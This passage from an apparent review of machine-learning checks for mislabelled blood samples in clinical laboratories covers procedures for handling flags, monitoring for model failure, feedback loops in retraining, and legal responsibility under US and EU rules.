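With the improved rules, agreement rose by 22 percentage points, but the number of wrong releases more than doubled. The rules avoided about 20 needless holds for each extra wrong release. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what was wrong with the released reports, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown the trade-off. The 442 wrong releases are 2.1% of all reports, 2.8% of those released and 24% of those the panel would have held, so the error rate depends heavily on the denominator.

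Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want researchers to report the rates of wrong holds and wrong releases separately, along with the amount of manual review and the handling of critical results. Separate reporting is also useful for WBIT errors because staff notice the two kinds of mistake unequally. Every wrong hold means a phone call and an impatient doctor, but staff hear about hardly any wrong releases. A laboratory that adjusts its threshold according to complaints will therefore keep raising it.

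### Handling one flag

Researchers who build WBIT models have written little about what should happen after a sample is flagged. The international quality standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189:2022, covers defined responsibilities, documentation and traceability, but is not specific to AI. The procedure here is therefore inferred from the cases and tests already discussed, and a laboratory would have to adapt it to its own rules for transfusion samples and critical results.

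Four separate delta checks would have passed the tube with Patient D's label and Patient E's blood. If the model flags it, the technician on duty should first hold everything from the same draw, including D's chemistry results and transfusion sample, and warn the blood bank immediately.

Next, the technician compares the name on the tube with the name on the screen, because the laboratory can make mistakes such as registering a tube under the wrong patient or sticking a second label over the first. Rerunning the sample can reveal a clot or a fault in the analyser, but it cannot show that the blood came from the wrong patient, because the same blood will give the same results.

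The other tubes from the draw may help. If D's chemistry results also differ from D's history, the whole draw probably came from somebody else. If they fit D's history well, either the nurse mislabelled only one tube or something else changed the blood count. Fluid from a drip is a common cause, and some kinds are easy to recognise. Lorde and colleagues describe a rule for staff that Baron and colleagues derived from a decision tree. Under this rule, a glucose above 44 mmol/L with a low or normal anion gap (a figure calculated from the blood salts) suggests that sugar solution got into the tube. The rule identified 14 of 19 contaminated samples with glucose that high, with no false alarms.

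Blood group is the strongest evidence available without taking another blood sample. Suppose D is group O and E is group A. The technician's next step should depend on which tubes do not match.

| Current tube | Previous tube | Group on file | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | O | O | The current tube holds somebody else's blood | Cancel the current results and take a new sample |
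| O | A | O | The previous tube held somebody else's blood | Release the current results and correct the earlier report |
| A | O | None | One tube is wrong, but it isn't clear which | Take a new sample |
| O | O | O | A mix-up is less likely but still possible | Look for another cause, and take a new sample if there is none |

The table assumes that D has had no recent transfusion of another group and no bone-marrow transplant.

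A tube contaminated with drip fluid shows the correct blood group but the wrong haemoglobin, so a matching group doesn't mean the results are right. In AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025), expert reviewers judged 5.3% of the blood counts they examined from one American centre, and 3.7% from another, to be contaminated. A technician who clears a flag as soon as the groups match could release a result that leads to a needless transfusion.

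While the test is running, somebody should call the ward and ask who took the blood, where they labelled it, and which patients they took blood from before and after. They should also ask whether D has had a transfusion, a bleed or dialysis since the last sample. An open answer such as "I did the whole bay and labelled them at the desk" is more useful than a yes when asked if the label is right.

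If doubt remains, the ward takes a new sample with a full identity check, preferably with a different person drawing the blood, as for a second transfusion sample. Staff should not relabel the old tube with E's name, even when they are fairly sure whose blood it is, because a wrong guess would create a second error. They should keep the tube, since they may need it to find the other patient.

Finally, the laboratory has to correct anything it has already reported, marking the old values as wrong and telling the doctor directly. The doctor may have prescribed something because of the first version and will not necessarily open the record again. Day and colleagues write that the Mayo Clinic laboratory usually corrected a misreported kidney stone result and informed the doctor within a day. That is quick enough for a kidney stone, but a patient can be given a transfusion within the hour because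 of a falsely low haemoglobin result.

### Finding the other patient

Whether anyone took D's blood, and where it went, depends on what happened at the bedside. If the nurse swapped two sets of labels, D's blood is in a tube with E's name on it and E's record is wrong as well. If the nurse took E's blood thinking E was D, nobody has taken D's blood and there is no second mislabelled tube. If the nurse meant to take E's blood but put D's details on the tube, the laboratory is still waiting for a sample from E.

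To find whose blood is in a flagged tube, the laboratory can begin by listing all samples taken on the same ward at about the same time, and all requests for which no tube has arrived. The model can shorten the list if staff pair the flagged tube's results with the previous results of every other patient on the ward and look for a low score, which suggests a match. With 20 patients and the Sydney model's sensitivity of 96.8% on simulated errors, an average of only 0.6 wrong pairings would also look like a match. The real number would be higher because patients on the same ward resemble each other, but blood groups could rule out most of the remaining candidates. No study has tried this, although laboratories already have everything it requires.

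Until the search is over, the laboratory should hold the results of any likely candidate and warn the blood bank about them too. If the search fails, the safest course is to take new samples from everyone whose blood the same person drew on that round and repeat the tests. This could mean half a dozen extra blood draws, which seems justified when one of those patients may have someone else's haemoglobin result in their record.

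### Results that cannot wait

If D is bleeding heavily, holding the result could do more harm than the error. The laboratory should then telephone the result, warn that the tube may contain another patient's blood, and ask for a new sample at once. A comment in the computer record is not enough, because a doctor in a hurry may look only at the number.

The strength of the warning depends on the threshold. If one flag in ten marks a real error, the result is probably D's and the doctor can use it cautiously. If six in ten do, the result is probably somebody else's, and the doctor would do better to rely on D's condition and a bedside haemoglobin measurement, which takes a few minutes. If D needs blood before the laboratory has confirmed the blood group, the hospital can give group O red cells, as it would for any patient whose group is unknown.

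A warning will not always change what a doctor does. In the Irish case, a doctor prescribed blood despite the laboratory's query, so the caller should ask what the doctor intends to do with the result. Every hold also needs a time limit, after which a senior member of staff must decide. Without one, a result held by the evening shift could still be waiting the next morning.

### When the model raises no flag

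An unflagged sample can still be mislabelled, but staff may come to treat the lack of a flag as proof that the label is right, since most samples will never be flagged. Suppose the model catches three quarters of errors. For an ordinary sample, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of a mix-up from about 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 13,000. But if a technician already has a reason for suspicion, such as a nurse's remark about two patients with the same surname, and puts the chance at 20%, the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 6%. The technician should then keep investigating.

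The model does not score samples without a recent earlier result, so the lack of a flag on one of them is no evidence that it is labelled correctly. The software should mark these samples "not checked" so that nobody mistakes them for samples the model has passed.

If reviewers in Sydney had stopped looking for mix-ups altogether, the laboratory would have missed only about two of the roughly fourteen errors it detected with the model's help. So while the model works, it adds more detections than staff complacency takes away. But if the model fails and nobody notices, the laboratory misses both the errors the model would have caught and those staff would have caught if they had not come to rely on it. Most of the safeguards should therefore be aimed at detecting a failed model.

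Laboratories already check some of the results their software has passed. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial in which a system passed 4,540 results and two senior technologists reviewed 1 in 30 of them (151). They found no wrong releases, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or about 90 wrong releases among the 4,540.

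This method is far weaker still for WBIT errors, which reviewers would have to look for by testing blood groups instead of reading results. A laboratory that tested 20 unflagged tubes a week for a year would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any errors if the true rate were 0.03%. A small programme like this couldn't measure the model's sensitivity, but it may be worth running because finding three errors would be strong evidence that mix-ups are much more common than thought.

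Planted errors can show whether the model's sensitivity has changed. Once a month, the laboratory could use a computer to swap a few thousand recent results between patients, run the model on them and compare its sensitivity with the previous month's. No patient or technician needs to be involved. This tests only the model. To test the whole chain, the laboratory has to send an occasional simulated error through the live system under a dummy patient's name, and record whether the software holds it and what the person on duty does. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. At a threshold that produces less than one real flag a week, the tests would also give staff practice they otherwise wouldn't get.

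When the model produces no flags, it may have found nothing or it may have crashed. At the stricter Sydney threshold, which produced 15 flags in 22 weeks, about half of all weeks would pass without a flag, and a given run of three weeks would have none about 13% of the time. A crash could therefore easily go unnoticed for a month. The simplest remedy is to run a dummy sample every morning that the model should always flag, with an alarm if it doesn't.

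Flags at that threshold are also too rare to reveal gradual changes, so the laboratory should count samples above a much lower score. If 1% of samples normally score above this lower level, the Sydney laboratory would expect about 17 a week. A count of 34 would be four standard deviations above normal and would almost never happen by chance.

The measurements themselves can reveal a problem even earlier. If the MCV of a correctly labelled patient usually changes by about 1 fL between samples, the average change over a day's 250 samples should stay within about 0.13 fL of its normal value. A new analyser that reads 0.5 fL too high would be obvious on the first day. This is a form of patient-based quality control, which uses patients' results to detect measurement faults. Lorde and colleagues describe a random forest that used changes in patients' results to detect a shift in lymphocyte counts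 after a median of five patients, compared with 72 for the best conventional method. The researchers had first removed the highest and lowest quarters of the data, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. A change in the mix of patients, for example when a new cancer ward opens, can also look like a change in the analyser.

PPV, the share of flags that are real errors, takes longer to assess. If it is normally 60%, five false alarms in a row would happen by chance only about once in five years at the Sydney rate, so such a run would be a good reason to investigate. PPV also falls when the wards make fewer mistakes, so the laboratory should track false alarms per 1,000 samples as well.

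A named person should look at these figures. ADLM warns that hospitals often spread responsibility for AI tools over several departments and suppliers, which leaves it unclear who is accountable.

**Retesting after changes.** A software update and a new analyser need different tests. After an update, the laboratory can rerun the model on stored results from old samples and check that every score is unchanged. This would reveal a change of units, for instance, but it wouldn't show how the model performs with a new analyser, because the stored results came from the old one. For a new analyser, the laboratory has to measure some samples on both machines and then simulate errors in the new machine's results.

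If the change is large, the laboratory can return the model to what Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad call silent deployment, in which it scores live samples without affecting their release. They also recommend a period of silent deployment before first use, because it shows how many false alarms staff would face without letting a bad model do harm.

**Working without the model.** When the model is down, the software can either hold every result or release results without a score. The Iowa laboratory processes almost 700 blood counts a day, so at a rate of 0.03% it would see about one WBIT error every five days. Holding every result to catch so few errors would delay hundreds of patients a day, some of them urgently ill. It is better to wait a minute or two for the model and then let autoverification proceed. When the model is running again, it can score the backlog, and staff can follow up any flags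 and correct the reports. The old delta checks are crude compared with the model, but they should stay switched on throughout because they are the only automatic check left when it is down.

### When the model's own decisions become training data

A laboratory that retrains its model on recent results may train it partly on results that the model influenced. Day's group reported this feedback loop in the 2026 paper cited by Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad. The system in that paper was probably the kidney-stone program, since several of the same people wrote both papers.

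A technologist might classify a stone as pure calcium oxalate when the algorithm classifies it as a mixture. If the technologist looks again, defers to the algorithm and enters "mixture", the next version is trained on that label. If that version also outputs "mixture", the laboratory counts the result as correct, although the agreement may only show that the technologist deferred to the first version. If the first version was wrong, the new one has learned the same error, and the test can't reveal it because the answer key contains that error too.

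WBIT models are partly protected, because a computer creates the errors they train on and staff don't have to recognise them. But the correct pairs still come from the laboratory's records, which the model affects. Suppose 500 of 100,000 correctly labelled samples show a sharp change because of chemotherapy, bleeding or dialysis. The model wrongly flags 100 of them, and the laboratory cancels those results and takes new samples. The database then contains only 400 sharp changes, so the next version learns that they are a fifth rarer in correct samples than they are. It therefore gives patients with such changes higher scores and flags more of them. When the laboratory tests the new version on the same database, the 100 most difficult cases are missing, so the false-alarm rate looks lower than it will be in use.

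Missed errors distort the data in the opposite direction. They stay in the record as correct pairs, so each new version of the model learns to accept the kind of mix-up that the last one missed. This effect is probably small because errors are so rare.

Simulations of hospital models suggest that the loop can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a study in which one model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In another scenario, a model that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the hospital was already using another model to predict kidney injury. These models predicted illness, which doctors can prevent, and it is not known whether a WBIT model would lose as much. But even a 1% loss would turn 100 false alarms per 100,000 samples into about 1,100.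 The second scenario also matters for a laboratory that runs a contamination model alongside its WBIT model, since each would remove samples needed to train the other.

The simulation study recommended recording how and when predictions influence decisions. A laboratory would therefore store every score and record whether anyone saw it, what they did and how they settled the case. Results that staff cancelled because of a flag should stay in a research copy of the database. If blood groups or a new sample later show that the label was right, those results should be counted among the correct pairs. If somebody cleared a flag only by rereading the numbers, the sample should not count as confirmed, either as mislabelled or as correctly labelled.

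## Who is answerable: law, accreditation and professional guidance

If a model misses a WBIT error and a patient is harmed, the laboratory director, the maker of the model and the hospital whose staff labelled the tube may all be answerable. How the law divides responsibility depends first on whether the model is a medical device. The maker of a device must show that it is safe and works, often to an outside assessor before anyone uses it. If the model is only an internal quality tool, as a delta check normally is, it needs no outside approval and the laboratory has most of the duties.

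In ADLM's interview about the Philadelphia model, Stephen Master described its output as operational safety alerts, which "may or may not have some of the same regulatory issues" as a diagnostic result. There are good arguments either way in American law.

### Device or quality tool?

American law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A WBIT model flags tubes that may hold another patient's blood and does not diagnose disease, which favours treating it as a quality tool. In 2016 Congress also removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software that supports hospital administration, and the statute lists laboratory workflow as an example of such support.

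However, the exclusion for software that stores and displays laboratory results does not cover software meant to interpret or analyse them, and a WBIT model analyses them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also classes blood-bank software as a device, including software that confirms a patient's identity at the point of transfusion. Confirming identity is also an operational safety check, so calling a WBIT flag "operational" does not settle whether the model is a device.

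A further exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's current guidance on it is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four conditions in the table to qualify, and a WBIT model meets some of them more easily than others.

| Condition for the exclusion | Does a WBIT model meet it? |
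|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic instruments, or patterns from devices that acquire signals | Probably, because it uses finished results and not the analyser's raw readings, though a series of results might count as a pattern |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Yes, because blood results are medical information |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease | Doubtful, because a warning about a label is not advice about a disease |
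| The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | A simple decision tree does, but a neural network may not |

A model that fails a condition cannot use this exclusion, but whether it is a device still depends on its purpose. It therefore matters who receives the flag. A flag sent to a technician to prompt a label check looks like quality control, while one sent to stop a doctor acting on a haemoglobin result is meant to influence treatment. The Philadelphia team planned to alert clinicians, so its model is closer to being a device than Farrell's weekly list for the laboratory.

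The condition about reviewing the basis for the software's output favours software whose reasoning a professional can check and reject, but the volunteers in Farrell's experiment made the results worse when they did this. A laboratory that forbids staff to cancel flags in this way would find it harder to claim the exclusion.

FDA guidance is not binding, and it can change quickly. Critics of the 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software thought it imposed limits with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it in January 2026 without asking for public comment, and the new text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). A laboratory would be wise to record who receives its flags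 and what they are for, since its legal position depends heavily on both.

A hospital that builds a WBIT model only for its own laboratory could also argue that the software is part of a professional service. A federal court in Texas used similar reasoning in March 2025 about laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. It struck down a 2024 FDA rule that would have regulated these tests as devices, reasoning that they are professional services and not manufactured products. The FDA withdrew the rule that September. The ruling does not directly cover a WBIT model, which is not a test, and a company that sells the same model to many hospitals could hardly make this argument.

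### What American laboratories must already do

The laboratory has duties under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) whatever the FDA decides about the model. The CLIA regulations (published online as eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*) do not mention WBIT models, but several provisions affect how a laboratory could use one.

The most relevant provision requires a laboratory to have written policies, which its staff must follow, that ensure "positive identification" of a specimen from its collection or receipt until the laboratory reports the results. This covers more than barcode scanning at the bedside. The laboratory also needs policies on how to label samples and when to reject them.

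Another provision requires a system for spotting results that look inconsistent with the patient's age, sex or diagnosis, with the distribution of patients' results, or with other measurements. A WBIT model could do part of this. However, the list does not mention the patient's own earlier results, so the provision is hard to read as requiring a delta check, let alone a machine-learning model.

**Validation.** Before reporting results from a "test system" that the FDA has not cleared, a laboratory must establish the system's accuracy, precision and other relevant measures of performance. With an unmodified, FDA-cleared system, it only has to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures. If these rules covered models that detect mislabelled samples, a laboratory that retrained a vendor's cleared model on its own patients' data would have modified it, and would have to establish its performance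 itself.

But the regulations define a test system as the instructions, instruments, reagents and supplies needed to perform a test and generate results. A laboratory can produce a blood count without a WBIT model, so the validation rule does not clearly apply to such a model. According to CDC (2024), members of a workgroup advising the government on CLIA wanted to add the software algorithm "used to generate a test result" to the definition. Even that change would probably leave out a WBIT model, which only checks results that already exist. The workgroup also commented that the definition must cover components that affect what a doctor uses to make a decision. That wording would more likely cover a model that can hold back a result.

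The rules on reporting give a stronger reason to validate the model. They require the laboratory's systems to send results accurately, reliably and on time from data entry to their final destination. A model that can hold back results is part of that route, and a laboratory that had never tested the model could not easily show that the route is reliable.

The laboratory must immediately alert the person who ordered a test if the result suggests imminent danger to life. There is no exception for results that might belong to someone else, so if the software holds a haemoglobin result of 50 g/L, someone must still telephone it through, with a warning that the sample may be mislabelled. When any result will be late, the laboratory must decide whether to tell the ward, based on how urgent the result is.

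Laboratories keep written procedures for their tests, and the director must approve, sign and date each change before staff use it. Lowering the model's threshold to catch more errors changes which results staff investigate, so a careful laboratory would treat it as a change of procedure rather than leave the decision to the data scientist who maintains the model.

In the United States, a laboratory that detects an error in a reported result must promptly notify the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. A flag alone probably does not count as a detected error, especially if nine flags in ten are false alarms, but a blood-group mismatch that staff cannot explain by a transfusion or transplant probably does. If Farrell's study had taken place there, the laboratory would have had to correct the twelve confirmed errors, even though they came to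 light in a research project, because it had already reported the results.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces CLIA, and its inspectors work from the *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025). They expect a corrected report to be clearly recognisable as corrected, and the laboratory's records to show when staff found the error and when they told the doctor. If inspectors find serious failings, CMS can suspend, limit or revoke the laboratory's certificate.

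The laboratory director is responsible for the whole operation, including the steps before and after the measurement. The director can delegate work but, in the words of the regulation, "remains responsible for ensuring that all duties are properly performed". Anyone who takes over a task must also have the right qualifications, and software has none, so a director cannot hand responsibility to a model. The director must also state in writing what each member of staff may do and whose review a result needs before release. For a WBIT model, that written statement should specify who can clear a hold and on what evidence.

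Many American laboratories get their certificates through an accreditation body such as the College of American Pathologists. Its inspection checklists have long covered autoverification, and laboratories must test their release rules and be able to switch them off quickly. An inspector could reasonably require the same testing and quick switch-off for a model that decides which results autoverification may release.

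### The European Union

The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices (2017/746) covers software meant to provide information from specimens about, for example, a disease, a predisposition or the effect of a treatment. It does not list whose blood is in the tube as one of these kinds of information. A developer could therefore argue that a wrong-blood-in-tube (WBIT) model falls outside the regulation, as an ordinary laboratory information system does. That argument is weaker if the developer advertises the model as a way to prevent wrong diagnoses or transfusions.

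If the model is a device, a company that sells it will usually need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for the EU market. A hospital can avoid this by making the device for its own use, on several conditions:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system, and the laboratory complies with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules.
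- It publishes a declaration that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and explains any that it does not fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

From the end of 2030, the hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, a condition the EU postponed in 2024. The hospital could easily do so at present, since laboratories cannot readily buy a WBIT model.

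Hospital La Fe in Valencia could run its own model under these conditions, but the ban on transfers means it would lose the exemption if it gave the trained model to a hospital with a different owner. It could instead publish the method so that the other hospital could train a model on its own patients' data. That may be clinically better anyway, but a hospital without a data scientist could not do it.

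The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a diagnostic device is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. A commercial WBIT model would therefore normally be high-risk if it counts as a device. A model that a hospital makes for itself apparently would not be, because no notified body assesses it. Oddly, the stricter rules would then cover a vendor's product tested in twenty hospitals but not a model that one person built for a single hospital, although the second could easily be more dangerous. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, and for AI in regulated products they now apply from 2 August 2028.

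Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention under-reliance, which was the bigger problem among Farrell's volunteers. Training that covers only automation bias could make under-reliance worse.

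A laboratory can probably forbid staff to cancel a flag by rereading the results and still meet Article 14's requirement that outputs can be reversed. The article requires that somebody can override the system, in a way that suits the risk and the circumstances, but not that every technician can do so for any reason. A laboratory could let staff clear a hold with new evidence, and let a senior scientist switch the model off if the flags stop making sense. Nobody has yet tested this reading in court.

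### What professional bodies recommend

In February 2026, ADLM (2026) called on Congress and federal agencies to update CLIA to cover AI systems explicitly. It also asked federal agencies and professional societies to agree guidelines for validating AI tools, and vendors to give laboratories the data and technical resources to check an algorithm independently. For a WBIT model, that would mean letting a laboratory test the product on thousands of its own simulated swaps before buying it. A vendor that allowed only a demonstration on selected cases would be withholding the most important figure, the false-alarm rate on the laboratory's own patients.

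Much of ADLM's concern is about bias against historically marginalised groups. Such bias could arise even in a model that compares patients with their own earlier results. Some models exclude recently transfused patients, who include many people with sickle cell disease. In the United States, most people with this disease are Black. Such a model would protect these patients less than others, and its overall accuracy would not reveal this. A laboratory can check by identifying which patients never receive a score.

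ADLM also asks federal agencies to help make results from different laboratories more comparable. This would make it easier to move a WBIT model between hospitals, because the model would be less likely to flag a sample as another patient's when only the analyser had changed.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite recommendations on AI from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) and its European counterpart, the EFLM, as a sign of how fast the field is growing. The IFCC working group's 2023 recommendations on machine learning, with Master as first author, cover how to develop, test and publish models so that others can trust and reproduce them. A laboratory can draw useful questions for a developer from them, but they do not specify who is answerable for an error. Because the advice is voluntary, no regulator can close a laboratory for ignoring it, though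 a court might still use it as evidence of what a careful laboratory would have done.

### A missed mix-up

Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on two patients' tubes, and a patient with heart failure now appears to have a haemoglobin of 68 g/L. The model scores the sample 0.985, just below the laboratory's threshold of 0.99, so autoverification releases the result. A doctor prescribes two units of red cells that the patient does not need, and the extra volume causes fluid on the lungs. Compensation law varies between countries, but the director, the vendor and the hospital would each need much the same evidence in any country.

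The director would have to show that the laboratory tested the model before use, chose the threshold for a reason, and kept its other checks running. A missed error does not prove that anybody was at fault, because a model that catches three quarters of errors misses the rest even when it works as intended. One miss is also weak evidence that the model had failed. If there was a 1% chance that it was down that day, the miss raises this only to about 4%. To show that the model was working, the director needs a log showing that it scored that morning's dummy sample correctly.

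The stored score of 0.985 creates a difficulty that a laboratory without a model would not face. The patient's lawyer can point out that the software gave the sample a high score and nobody checked it. The director can reply that many other samples score fairly high and that nearly all of them would be false alarms, as they were in Sydney. This reply is much more convincing if the director recorded the reasoning when choosing the threshold. Deleting the scores to avoid the problem would be a mistake, because the laboratory would lose its evidence that the model was working.

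The director would also have to show when staff told the doctor about the swap, when they corrected the report, and whether they also corrected the other patient's record. A laboratory with a good defence for missing the error could still have broken the rules by taking two days to correct it after finding it.

If the model had flagged the sample and a technician had cleared it by rereading the results, the director would be in a weaker position, because the laboratory would have dismissed a specific warning without new evidence. A written procedure forbidding this would help the director only if staff normally followed it.

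The vendor would have to show that the model performed as promised and that the instructions stated its limits, such as the patients it cannot score and the units it requires. If the investigation finds that the connection sent haemoglobin in grams per decilitre to a model designed for grams per litre, the fault is probably the vendor's if the vendor built the connection, or the hospital's if its IT department built it from clear instructions. In the second case, the director will also have to explain why testing did not reveal the error. The contract should set out these responsibilities and say who must give warning of a software update.

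Vendors also face a new EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not negligence. A missed error would not automatically be a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a statistical model to catch every one, though a vendor that had advertised "no more mix-ups" would find that harder to argue. A hospital that develops its own model has no vendor to share the blame and must produce the evidence about design and testing itself.

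**The hospital** would have to explain the swap, which happened at the bedside. Even with a model in the laboratory, the hospital must still train staff, provide enough of them and make identity checks practical. After HSSIB's findings about fatigue and interruptions, saying only that the nurse broke the rules would be a poor defence. The hospital would also have to explain the transfusion. If the patient looked well and had no sign of bleeding, a doctor might have been expected to repeat such a surprising result before prescribing blood.

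A hospital without a model could instead face the complaint that it should have had one. The CLIA regulations do not require a model. Because no laboratory is known to use one routinely, a patient would also struggle to show that a careful hospital would have done so. That could change once a few large hospitals run such models successfully and suppliers build them into ordinary laboratory software.
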